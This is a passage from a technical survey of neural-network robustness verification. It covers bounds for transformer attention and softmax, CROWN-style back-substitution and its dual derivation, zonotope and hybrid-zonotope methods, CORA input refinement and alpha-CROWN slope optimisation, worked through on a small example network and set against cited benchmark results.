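*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax as a whole. On three attention networks for MNIST, linear versions of these bounds certified considerably more of 500 test images than earlier linear bounds did.

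Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of the problem exactly. They minimise the softmax-weighted average of fixed token coefficients when each score has its own interval. If all scores but one are fixed, the average only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the minimum occurs with every score at an end of its interval. The tokens with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest. Sorting the K tokens by coefficient therefore leaves only K + 1 combinations to check, instead of 2ᴷ. For two tokens with coefficients 0 and 1 and scores in [−1, 1], the minimum is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

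No method that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients can give a tighter bound. On small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 using 16 image patches, this step certified 77.8% of correctly classified images at ε = 0.03, compared with 20.3% for CROWN, a standard method based on substitution. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the query–key product is the real obstacle to certifying transformers, whereas Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame the softmax. He proves that the exact worst case for a single head takes polynomial time to compute if the query is fixed and the other tokens vary in boxes, but that the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can also vary. The gains from *Vertex-Softmax* are consistent with these results. They show that earlier softmax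 relaxations were needlessly loose and could be replaced, but the hardness of the product applies to every method.

Ataei also points out that relaxing one operation at a time adds up the largest error of each operation, even if no single input produces all of those errors. His method instead relaxes the products jointly and bounds the exponential from above by a chord and from below by the function itself. This requires a more general solver than a linear program does, and more computation.

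*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids relaxing the query–key product in some models by describing the possible tokens with polynomials. This works for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. But GPT-2 normalises its tokens before computing this product, which introduces an error that the method has to bound.

### The size of certified transformers

Researchers have certified only small transformers with linear relaxations. Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, eight attention heads per layer and a hidden size of 512. They also tested a four-layer TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, they let one word's vector move by up to ε and searched for the largest ε they could certify. The certified ε was up to 3.6 times as large as with the 2020 method on the six-layer networks, but similar on one-layer networks.

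These certificates have limits even for the models tested. They cover a synonym only if its vector lies within ε of the original word's. The standard networks also leave the variance out of their normalisation layers, which makes them easier to bound.

The benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition show a similar pattern. Ladner and colleagues describe two image transformers with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which their proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow. Each pixel value may change by 1/255. Another benchmark contains image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but its perturbation set has only five dimensions.

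Ataei tested his method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. His bounds were tighter than those of CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. He bounded each head separately, for changes to its normalised input tokens, so the results do not certify the output of the whole model.

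## Turning the inequalities into equations and substituting back to the input

We needed only the upper inequalities to find the largest s that the triangle relaxation allows, because both activations have positive coefficients in s. A similar shortcut for deep networks replaces the linear-programming solver with a series of matrix multiplications, but gives somewhat looser bounds.

### One line for each neuron

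Each unstable ReLU neuron now keeps one lower line and one upper line:

αz ≤ x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord from the triangle relaxation. The triangle's two lower lines, x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, correspond to α = 0 and α = 1. Any slope in between is also valid, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

Suppose we want to minimise v·x + v0, where x contains the activations of one layer. A neuron with a positive coefficient contributes least when its activation is as small as possible, which puts it on its lower line. A neuron with a negative coefficient contributes least when its activation is as large as possible, which puts it on its upper line. So we can treat one inequality per neuron as an equation:

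- if vi ≥ 0, set xi = α·zi
- if vi < 0, set xi = u(zi − l)/(u − l)

Replacing the inequalities with equations is called the equality relaxation. Substituting these equations removes the activations and leaves a linear function of the pre-activations. The pre-activations are affine functions of the previous layer's activations, so we can repeat the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. Most papers call this procedure back-substitution, while Salman and colleagues describe it as a greedy solution of the relaxed problem. To find a maximum instead of a minimum, we swap the two lines.

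For the largest d in the small network, a1 goes on its upper line and a2, which has coefficient −1, on its lower line:

d ≤ (z1/2 + 1) − α·z2 = (½ − α)x1 + (½ + α)x2 + 1.

The table gives this bound and the bounds on s for three slopes.

| Bound | In terms of the inputs | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 | Intervals | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper bound on s | x1 + 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
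| lower bound on s | 2α·x1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| upper bound on d | (½ − α)x1 + (½ + α)x2 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The upper bound on s is the same as the linear program's. The other two bounds depend on α, and both are looser than the interval bounds when α = 1.

### Why the equations are sound

The equation a1 = z1/2 + 1 is false for most inputs. At (0, 0), for example, a1 is 0 but the equation gives 1. Adding equations to a minimisation shrinks the feasible set, which can raise the minimum above m and make the certificate unsound. For example, putting both neurons on their lower lines with α = 0 when minimising 2.5 − s gives a minimum of 2.5, although the true value at (1, 0) is 0.5.

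The sign rule avoids this because it always uses the worst case. If vi is positive, multiplying the lower inequality by vi gives vi·xi ≥ vi·α·zi. If vi is negative, multiplying the upper inequality by vi reverses it, so vi·xi is at least vi times the upper line. Adding these inequalities over a layer shows that substitution never increases the expression's value for any input in S. This holds at every layer, so the final linear function is a lower bound on the output throughout S. The argument requires only that the hidden bounds are sound, not that the equations are true.

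Substitution also gives the exact minimum of the two-line program if the lines don't cross at any value of z that the earlier constraints allow. Otherwise, its bound is still valid but may be looser. The program excludes any z at which the lower line is above the upper line, because no activation could satisfy both inequalities. Substitution ignores this restriction because it uses only one of the lines.

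The lines never cross strictly between l and u, so the problem can arise only if the earlier constraints allow z to leave that range. This can happen when l or u comes from a different, tighter method. Suppose the earlier constraints allow z to fall to −3, but a tighter method has proved that z lies in [−1, 2]. With α = 1/3, the lower line is z/3 and the upper line is 2(z + 1)/3. They cross at z = −2, so the program's smallest activation is −2/3. Substitution instead evaluates the lower line at z = −3, which gives −1.

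### The cost of keeping one lower line

Most of the tightness lost relative to the triangle relaxation comes from discarding one of its two lower lines. Take the expression s − x1, whose true minimum is 0. Placing both neurons on their lower lines gives

s − x1 ≥ α(z1 + z2) − x1 = (2α − 1)x1.

The minimum of this bound is −1 for both α = 0 and α = 1. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines and gives the exact answer, 0. Back-substitution with α = ½ also gives 0, but the same slope gives a lower bound of −1 instead of 0 for s itself. The best slope therefore depends on the property, and optimising α for each property can recover much of the lost precision.

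### The complete backward pass

For a network with several hidden layers, the pass keeps a vector of coefficients v and a constant v0. To bound c·f(x) + c0 from below:

1. Start at the output with v = c and v0 = c0.
2. Go back through the affine map z = Wx + b. Add v·b to v0, then replace v with Wᵀv.
3. Go back through the activation functions. For each neuron, choose the lower line if its coefficient is positive or zero and the upper line if it is negative. Add the coefficient times the line's intercept to v0, then multiply the coefficient by the line's slope.
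4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v contains coefficients of the network's inputs.
5. Minimise v·x + v0 over S.

The neurons that are always on keep their coefficients in step 3, and those that are always off get a coefficient of 0.

No solver is necessary for step 5. If S contains all inputs within a distance ε of x0, the minimum is

L = v·x0 + v0 − ε‖v‖*,

where ‖v‖* is the dual norm of the coefficients. For the maximum-coordinate distance, the dual norm is the sum of their absolute values, because each coordinate can move by ε in the direction that lowers the output. For the Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of v. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, prove the same formula for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 1.

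To see the pass cross two hidden layers, we can feed s and d into a second ReLU layer and add the results: y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d). With α = 0 in the first layer, s lies in [0, 3] and d in [−2, 2]. The neuron for s is therefore always on, and only the neuron for d needs a relaxation. For the largest y:

- y ≤ s + d/2 + 1
- s + d/2 + 1 = 1.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 + 1
- 1.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 + 1 ≤ 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 3
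- 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 3 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3 ≤ 4.5

The true maximum is 4, and interval bounds give 6. Bounding s and ReLU(d) separately and adding their maxima, 3 and 2, would give 5. The backward pass gives a tighter bound because a2 raises s and lowers d, so its two contributions partly cancel before we bound a2.

A poor slope in the first layer also affects the second layer's lines. With α = 1, the ranges widen to [−2, 3] for s and [−3, 3] for d. Both neurons then look unstable, and the bound on y rises from 4.5 to 5.

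### Computing the hidden bounds

The lines in step 3 depend on l and u for every unstable neuron, so we must compute these bounds first. The tightest way to do this without a solver is to run the same backward pass from each neuron's pre-activation, with its row of W as the starting coefficients. As with the linear programs, we do this one layer at a time.

Back-substitution accounts for most of the computation. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one pass to that of a gradient computation, which also moves backwards through the network. But a layer with n neurons needs n passes for its lower bounds, which together amount to multiplying an n by n matrix by the weights of every earlier layer. Each product takes about n³ multiplications, while IBP takes about 2n² per layer. With 500 neurons in each of six layers, back-substitution needs roughly a thousand times as many multiplications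 as IBP if it calculates the upper and lower bounds separately.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) identify the hidden bounds as the part of their method that scales worst. The number of passes in their algorithm depends on the input size and the number of unstable neurons, so a network with few unstable neurons is much easier to handle.

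A common shortcut is to compute the hidden bounds with interval propagation and run only the final backward pass. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, measures how much tightness this loses on an MNIST network with standard training. They plot the share of images each method certifies as ε varies and use the area under the curve as a tightness score. The shortcut lowers the score from 3.36 to 2.15, still well above the 0.73 of interval propagation alone.

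Better use of hardware can also reduce running time without changing the bounds. According to the presentation *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, GPUPoly, a GPU implementation, is as precise as DeepPoly, one of the methods compared next, and significantly faster on most networks. Networks trained on PGD-attacked inputs are an exception.

### Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

Several methods from 2018 and 2019 use this backward pass and the same upper line for ReLU but differ in their choice of lower line.

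*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). The resulting set of possible activations is a zonotope. Since the slope doesn't depend on the sign of the coefficient, the lower and upper bounds have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants.

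CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, lets the two slopes differ and chooses the lower line separately for each neuron. It also accepts any activation function that we can bound with two lines, so step 3 works unchanged with the chords and tangents for sigmoid and tanh.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, derived the same kind of analysis from abstract interpretation. Their system, DeepPoly, combines linear inequalities with an interval for each neuron. They also split the analysis into cases to prove robustness to image rotations with linear interpolation, which they say was a first.

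CROWN and DeepPoly normally choose between α = 0 and α = 1. We can derive the choice by minimising the area between the two lines for z in [l, u]. The area under the upper line is u(u − l)/2. Subtracting the integral of αz leaves

area = u(u − l)/2 − α(u² − l²)/2.

This is a linear function of α, so an endpoint always gives the smallest area:

- if u is larger than |l|, the area is smallest at α = 1
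- if u is smaller than |l|, the area is smallest at α = 0
- if they are equal, every α gives the same area

The smallest area is half of (u − l) times the smaller of u and |l|. Fast-Lin's area is |l|u, twice the triangle's. For l = −0.5 and u = 2, the triangle has area 0.5, the area rule gives 0.625 and Fast-Lin gives 1.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so u equals |l|, and descriptions of CROWN differ on which α to use in this case. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, use α = 1, while Jovanović and colleagues use α = 0. Both choices give the same area, but the table above shows that α = 0 gives far better bounds on s and d.

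The area rule can also select a poor α when there is no tie, because the rule does not depend on the property being verified. If x1 ranges over [−0.9, 1.1] instead of [−1, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−1.9, 2.1] and the rule selects α = 1. The lower bound on s is then −1.8, although α = 0 would still give the true minimum of 0.

But on real networks, choosing the line for each neuron usually helps. Jovanović and colleagues used the same MNIST network as before to compare the methods, including hBox, which uses back-substitution but gives each unstable neuron the constant bounds 0 and u.

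| Method | Lower line when unstable | Upper line when unstable | Tightness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0, no substitution | u, no substitution | 0.73 |
| hBox | 0 | u | 1.76 |
| Fast-Lin | uz/(u − l) | chord | 3.00 |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 0 or z | chord | 3.36 |

IBP and hBox use the same constant bounds for unstable neurons, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from tracking dependencies through affine maps and stable neurons. Replacing the constant upper bound with a chord and the lower bound with a sloping line raises the score further. These scores come from a single network, and Jovanović and colleagues note that they vary with the architecture and training method.

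In the original experiments, Weng and colleagues measured the largest ε for which each method could certify an input. On small networks, the exact limit found by Reluplex was two to three times as large as the ε certified by their fast methods, but those methods ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, their certified ε was within 35% of the result from methods based on linear programming, and usually within about 10%, while the computation was 33 to 14,000 times faster. The fast methods could certify inputs for networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

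In some cases, the fast methods gave a larger ε than linear programming. Fast-Lin could not have done this with the same hidden bounds, because its parallelogram contains the triangle used in linear programming. The methods probably used different hidden bounds in those cases.

CROWN certified an ε up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods' computational efficiency as comparable. CROWN took about a minute on one core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

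### The same computation as a dual problem

Wong and Kolter derived the backward pass differently, using linear programming duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with one multiplier for each constraint of the original. When the original is a minimisation, the dual is a maximisation, and any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints, optimal or not, give a lower bound on the original minimum.

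For an unstable neuron, the triangle has three inequalities, each with a multiplier that cannot be negative:

- μ for x ≥ 0
- τ for x ≥ z
- λ for (u − l)x ≤ u(z − l)

Let v be the coefficient that reaches the neuron's activation from the later layers, and let v′ be the coefficient that the neuron passes on to its pre-activation. The constraints of the dual are then

v = μ + τ − (u − l)λ and v′ = τ − uλ.

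Wong and Kolter carry these coefficients with the opposite sign, but the equations are otherwise equivalent.

The key step is in the appendix of their paper. At the optimum, a multiplier can be positive only if its inequality is active, meaning that it holds as an equation. The upper line meets the lower lines only at the corners (l, 0) and (u, u), so for z strictly between l and u an upper and a lower inequality cannot both be active. Either λ is 0, or μ and τ are both 0. The sign of v determines which:

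- If v is positive, λ must be 0 and μ + τ = v. Writing τ = αv, with α between 0 and 1, gives v′ = αv.
- If v is negative, μ and τ must be 0 and λ = −v/(u − l). This gives v′ = uv/(u − l).

These are the slopes from step 3. The multiplier that remains positive identifies the line that the sign rule turns into an equation, and α gives the split of the weight between the triangle's two lower lines. The dual objective also matches. It is the sum of the biases and intercepts minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input coefficients.

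Two inequalities can be active together at a corner of the triangle. This can change the optimum only if the earlier constraints would otherwise push z beyond l or u, which is also when the lines cross. The bound is still valid then, because the multipliers above always satisfy the dual's constraints.

The derivation leaves α free, but Wong and Kolter fix it at u/(u − l). Positive and negative coefficients then use the same slope, so the backward pass is a linear function of the starting coefficients. Fast-Lin uses this slope too and produces the same bounds. Salman and colleagues show that choosing α by CROWN's rule in the dual recovers CROWN.

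Wong and Kolter compared their bounds with simple layer-by-layer ranges on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. At ε = 0.05, the first output stayed within [1.81, 1.85], while the layer-by-layer method gave [−11.68, 13.47], which is several hundred times as wide. The relaxed set followed the true set closely at this ε but became much looser at larger ε, as more neurons became unstable.

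The bounds were less useful on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter couldn't certify any images, although PGD failed to cause an error on about 18% of them. The largest ε they could certify for a correctly classified image was typically around 0.007.

### Networks with branches: auto_LiRPA and Luna

The five-step pass assumes that each layer feeds only into the next, but many networks have branches. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. The library auto_LiRPA, which supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN, therefore works on a computation graph. Each node is a simple operation, such as an affine map, ReLU or multiplication, and the edges show which results each operation uses.

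The expression s − x1 from earlier has such a branch, because x1 affects it both directly and through the two neurons. With α = ½, the path through the neurons contributes a coefficient of 1 for x1 and the direct path contributes −1. These coefficients add up to 0, so the bound is exact. Bounding the paths separately would give −1 for each, or −2 in total.

The backward pass therefore has to add the coefficients from all paths to a node before it goes further back. Li and colleagues write that auto_LiRPA counts, for each node, the later nodes that use that node's result, and lowers the count whenever one of them has passed back its coefficients. The node enters the queue only when its count reaches zero. At each node, positive coefficients multiply the lower linear bound and negative coefficients multiply the upper one, as in the sign rule. The final bound is sound if every node's linear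 bounds are sound.

The same algorithm can bound a network's derivatives. The chain rule expresses them as simple operations, so auto_LiRPA can add those operations to the graph and bound the result like any other output. This is useful in control, where stability proofs for continuous-time systems often require bounds on a gradient.

auto_LiRPA is a Python library. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ so that verifiers in other languages could use these methods without starting Python. It first runs IBP to find the unstable neurons, then uses backward passes to tighten their hidden bounds, and finishes with a pass from the output. It keeps the interval bounds for stable neurons. For ReLU this costs no tightness in the final pass, because the equation for a stable neuron doesn't depend on the exact values of l and u.

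Luna also has to avoid counting constants twice when paths meet. If a node adds two earlier results, Luna passes each input its coefficients but passes the accumulated constant only to the first.

One check in Luna's test suite confirms that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds on every test instance. The check is useful for finding programming errors on selected networks, but CROWN's bounds can be looser than interval bounds. In the small network, LeCates and Wu's rule for ties gives an upper bound of 3 on d, whereas intervals give 2. Tang's IBP-Lin avoids this loss by keeping the tighter bound.

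LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. Both tools also optimised the slopes α, so the results don't measure plain CROWN. With a limit of 300 seconds on ordinary processors, Luna finished computing bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two.

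On graphics processors, both tools finished every instance, and Luna's average times were about 1.5 to 3.8 times shorter than auto_LiRPA's. Start-up time explains much of the difference for small networks. On two tiny test networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds in total and auto_LiRPA took about 4.8 seconds, almost all of it start-up. Luna's advantage on the larger image classifiers must have other causes as well. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 45 seconds on ordinary processors and auto_LiRPA averaged 137, counting only the instances that both finished.

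## Writing the relaxation as equations with new bounded variables

In back-substitution, the equation for an unstable neuron depends on the sign of its coefficient, and it is false for most inputs. We can instead add a new variable to the equation so that it holds for every input. The same equation then works for both minima and maxima, and we can bound all the layers in one forward pass.

### One equation for a band

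Suppose a neuron's lower and upper lines have the same slope, λ. The region between them is a band, and its points are exactly those that satisfy

x = λz + μ + μe, with e between −1 and 1.

Setting e = −1 gives the lower line, x = λz, and setting e = 1 gives the upper line, x = λz + 2μ.

For an unstable ReLU, the band has to contain ReLU(z) for every z in [l, u]. If λ is between 0 and 1, the difference ReLU(z) − λz is 0 at z = 0 and grows in both directions, reaching −λl at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u. The height of the band must be at least the larger of these two numbers. Raising λ increases the first and decreases the second, so the height is smallest when they are equal:

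−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l), and μ is half of it:

μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The slope is the same as Fast-Lin's, so the band's area is again |l|u, twice the triangle's.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½ and a1 = z1/2 + ½ + e1/2. This equation holds for every input if e1 has the right value, which is −1 at (0, 0), 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The relaxation is loose because it drops the link between e1 and z1 and lets e1 take any value in [−1, 1].

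### The forward pass

If S is a box, we can write each input as its centre plus its radius times a variable in [−1, 1]. Every later quantity in the network is then a constant plus a weighted sum of variables in [−1, 1] that all neurons share. Calculating with such expressions is called affine arithmetic. The set of values that a layer's expressions can jointly take is a zonotope, a convex shape that is symmetric about its centre.

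An affine layer multiplies the constants and coefficients by W and adds b to the constants, which is exact. A neuron's upper bound u is its constant plus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and its lower bound l is the constant minus that sum. We keep the expression of an always-on neuron and replace that of an always-off neuron with 0. For an unstable neuron, we multiply the expression by λ, add μ to the constant, and add a new variable with coefficient μ.

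Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, whereas here we take them only to read off a range. Positive and negative contributions can therefore still cancel in later layers. In the small network, the inputs already lie in [−1, 1], so they can serve as the first two variables:

- s = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which lies in [−1, 3]
- d = x2 + (e1 − e2)/2, which lies in [−2, 2]

The upper bound on s is still 3, so this doesn't prove that s stays below 2.5. But the expressions also show how s and d depend on each other. Adding their ranges gives [−3, 5] for s + d, while adding the expressions gives x1 + x2 + 1 + e1, which lies in [−2, 4]. The true maximum of s + d is 4.

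The pass continues in the same way through a second hidden layer. For y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d), the range of s gives λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375, and the range of d gives ½ for both. The result is

y = 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.625·e1 + 0.125·e2 + 0.375·e3 + 0.5·e4 + 1.625,

which lies in [−1.25, 4.5]. The upper bound is the same as the one from back-substitution with α = 0.

The lower bounds on s and y are negative because the band lets an activation fall below 0, which interval propagation does not. By default, the verifier PyRAT runs interval propagation alongside its zonotopes and intersects the results (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). Doing the same here gives [0, 3] for s.

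Narrower ranges can also improve the zonotope itself. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives a ReLU step that first intersects the zonotope with a box, and states that the result is strictly smaller than without the box. But putting the narrower range into the formulas for λ and μ does not always help. Since s lies in [0, 3], we could treat its neuron as always on. The lower bound on y would then fall from −1.25 to −1.5, because the expression for s can still reach −1 and we would no longer multiply it by 0.75.

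### Comparison with back-substitution

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier that uses this forward pass, and derived λ and μ by minimising the band's area. An earlier zonotope verifier, AI2, used a generic method for ReLU that was slower and much less precise.

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, the back-substitution method with parallel lines. To see why, suppose that an activation has coefficient v in the output we want to minimise. Its contribution is

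v(λz + μ + μe).

The contribution is smallest at e = −1 when v is positive, which puts the neuron on its lower line, and at e = 1 when v is negative, which puts it on its upper line. This is the same sign rule as before, but we apply it once at the end instead of at every layer.

The amount of computation can differ, though. In a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 neurons, the forward pass and back-substitution need about the same number of multiplications if every neuron is unstable. Each stable neuron removes one variable from the forward pass, but back-substitution still has to carry coefficients through the neurons that are always on. The forward pass is therefore faster when few neurons are unstable.

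It can also need more memory, because it keeps a coefficient for every variable introduced so far. In this network, the expressions entering the last hidden layer may contain 784 + 5·500 = 3,284 variables, or about 1.6 million coefficients for 500 neurons. Back-substitution needs at most 500 × 784, or about 0.4 million, coefficients at once for a layer's lower or upper bounds.

On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ certified the same share of images as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. Some of the speedup may come from the implementation, since the core of DeepZ is written in C. DeepZ slowed as ε increased because more neurons were unstable and each added a variable.

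The following results are for larger networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses similar bounds. Singh and colleagues tested the first 100 test images of each dataset.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
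| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

Some images may really be vulnerable at ε = 0.3, so the decline from 97% to 37% does not show how loose the bounds are. However, the DeepPoly paper reports that DeepZ can lose significant precision at larger perturbations. DeepPoly and CROWN can choose a lower line that isn't parallel to the upper one, which a band with a single new variable can't represent. The DeepZ experiments include no figures for memory use, although the machine used for the convolutional and residual networks had 512 GB.

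To save time and memory, PyRAT merges variables when their number exceeds a set limit. The bounds remain sound, but some dependencies disappear. For example, we could replace (e1 + e2)/2 in s and (e1 − e2)/2 in d with two unrelated variables in [−1, 1]. The ranges of s and d would stay the same, but the range of s + d would widen from [−2, 4] to [−3, 5].

Sigmoid and tanh neurons almost always add a variable, and DeepZ and PyRAT choose different slopes for them. DeepZ uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, which for tanh on [−2, 2] gives x = 0.07z + 0.82e. PyRAT uses the slope of the chord for the sigmoid. The same rule for tanh on [−2, 2] gives x = 0.48z + 0.28e, a band with about a third of the area. However, this band allows activations up to 1.25, while DeepZ's stays within the true range of ±0.96. Which band is better depends on the later layers.

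### Constrained zonotopes

We can recover the triangle relaxation by adding the two inequalities that the band leaves out, x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z. Since x and z are both expressions in the shared variables, each inequality becomes a constraint on those variables. For a1 in the small network, the constraints are

- x1 + x2 + e1 + 1 ≥ 0, from a1 ≥ 0
- e1 + 1 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0, from a1 ≥ z1

The triangle's upper line needs no constraint because it is the band's upper line, where e1 = 1. A constrained zonotope is a zonotope with linear constraints on its variables, and it can represent any bounded convex polytope, symmetric or not.

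The original definition allows only equations as constraints. We can turn an inequality into an equation by adding another bounded variable, called a slack variable. In the first constraint, the left-hand side is never more than 4, so we can write it as 2 + 2t, with t between −1 and 1:

x1 + x2 + e1 = 1 + 2t.

This equation allows exactly the same values of x1, x2 and e1 as the inequality. PyRAT and the verifier CORA keep the inequalities.

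However, adding up absolute values no longer gives the tightest range. Finding that range requires solving a linear program, and solvers become slow as the number of constraints grows. PyRAT instead uses the dual problem. It multiplies each constraint's left-hand side by a non-negative number, subtracts the results from the expression to be minimised, and adds up absolute values as before. As in Wong and Kolter's dual, the bound is valid even if the multipliers aren't optimal, so PyRAT can improve them by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

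For s, the multipliers 0 give the old lower bound of −1. If we use ½ for the constraint from a1 ≥ 0 and ½ for the matching constraint from a2 ≥ 0, everything cancels:

x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2 − ½(x1 + x2 + e1 + 1) − ½(x1 − x2 + e2 + 1) = 0.

This proves that s ≥ 0, which is exact. The upper bound stays at 3, as it does for the linear program with triangles.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope also contains binary variables, which can only be −1 or 1. A binary variable can select one of ReLU's two straight pieces, so no relaxation is necessary. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations per neuron are enough to represent a ReLU network exactly. (Work on hBox uses the term "hybrid zonotope" in an unrelated sense.)

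This description grows only linearly with the number of neurons. *zonoLAB* (2023), which describes a MATLAB toolbox for these sets, gives an example network with two inputs and 40 ReLUs that approximates cos(x1) + sin(x2). The network's exact representation has 162 continuous variables, 40 binary variables and 120 equations.

But finding the range of the output requires solving a mixed-integer linear program over the binary variables, whose combinations correspond to the neurons' on/off patterns. The representation therefore moves the difficulty of exact verification to the solver but doesn't remove it. Lemesle and colleagues report that the method currently works only for small networks.

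### Narrowing the inputs with CORA

The inputs and outputs share variables, so a constraint on the output also constrains the inputs. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses this in CORA to discard inputs that are already provably safe. The title refers to a zonotope being the projection, or shadow, of a higher-dimensional cube with one dimension for each variable. The layers change the projection but leave the cube's existing dimensions the same.

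In the small network, suppose that some input violates the limit on s:

x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2 ≥ 2.5.

Since (e1 + e2)/2 is at most 1, x1 must be at least 0.5. Ehlers's method led to the same restriction. Repeating the forward pass with x1 in [0.5, 1] gives the same upper bound of 2.4 on s, which proves the limit. Ehlers tightens the hidden bounds with linear programs, but two forward passes are enough here.

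On larger problems, CORA combines this refinement with splitting. When it can't decide a problem, it divides the inputs or fixes a neuron as on or off, then narrows each part. Koller and colleagues measured the effect on two benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition.

| | Aircraft collision avoidance | Sentence classification |
|---|---|---|
| Average subproblems without refinement | 1,611 | 4,402 |
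| Average subproblems with refinement | 652 | 1,529 |
| Longest time without refinement | 32.5 s | 19.9 s |
| Longest time with refinement | 15.1 s | 12.4 s |
| Solved without refinement | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| Solved with refinement | 99.5% | 89.2% |

Refinement made each round slower, but it reduced the number of subproblems enough to shorten the longest runs. CORA also uses only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once. Solving batches of 1,024 this way, instead of one subproblem at a time on an ordinary processor, cut the longest time from 40.1 to 6.9 seconds on the aircraft benchmark and from 14.7 to 1.5 seconds on the sentence benchmark.

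CORA still used this refinement in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues list several other entrants that used zonotopes. NNV, for example, starts with a coarse relaxation, then tries a tighter one that uses zonotopes for pre-filtering, and turns to exact analysis only if both fail. PyRAT used the shared variables for a new type of property in the competition, which can relate several inputs or several networks.

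## Optimising the bounding lines, and the limit of treating neurons one at a time

Back-substitution gives a sound bound for every slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN and DeepPoly set α from l and u alone, so they often miss the slope that would prove the property. Adjusting the slopes to the property instead can make back-substitution as tight as the triangle relaxation. But the triangle relaxation is still loose, and no method that relaxes each neuron separately can be tighter with the same bounds on the hidden neurons.

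### Tuning the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed the method now known as α-CROWN. Each unstable neuron gets its own slope, and the lower bound L becomes a function of all the slopes. Computing L takes only matrix products and choices between lines, so the software that computes gradients for training can also compute how L changes with each slope. The method then improves the slopes by projected gradient ascent:

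1. Start with any slopes between 0 and 1, such as CROWN's.
2. Run the backward pass and compute L.
3. Move every slope a small step in the direction that raises L.
4. If a slope has left [0, 1], move it back to the nearer end.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Every pass gives a valid L, so we can stop at any time and keep the largest one. (The published formula for the lower bound has a minimum over α where it should have a maximum.) Each step takes one full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no steps.

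In the small network, the lower bound on s is the minimum of 2α·x1, which is −2α. Its derivative with respect to α is −2, so gradient ascent from α = 1 with a step size of 0.25 moves the slope to 0.5 and then to 0. The bound rises from −2 to −1 and then to the true minimum, 0. For s − x1, the bound is −|2α − 1|, so the search ends at α = ½ instead, where the bound is again the true minimum, 0.

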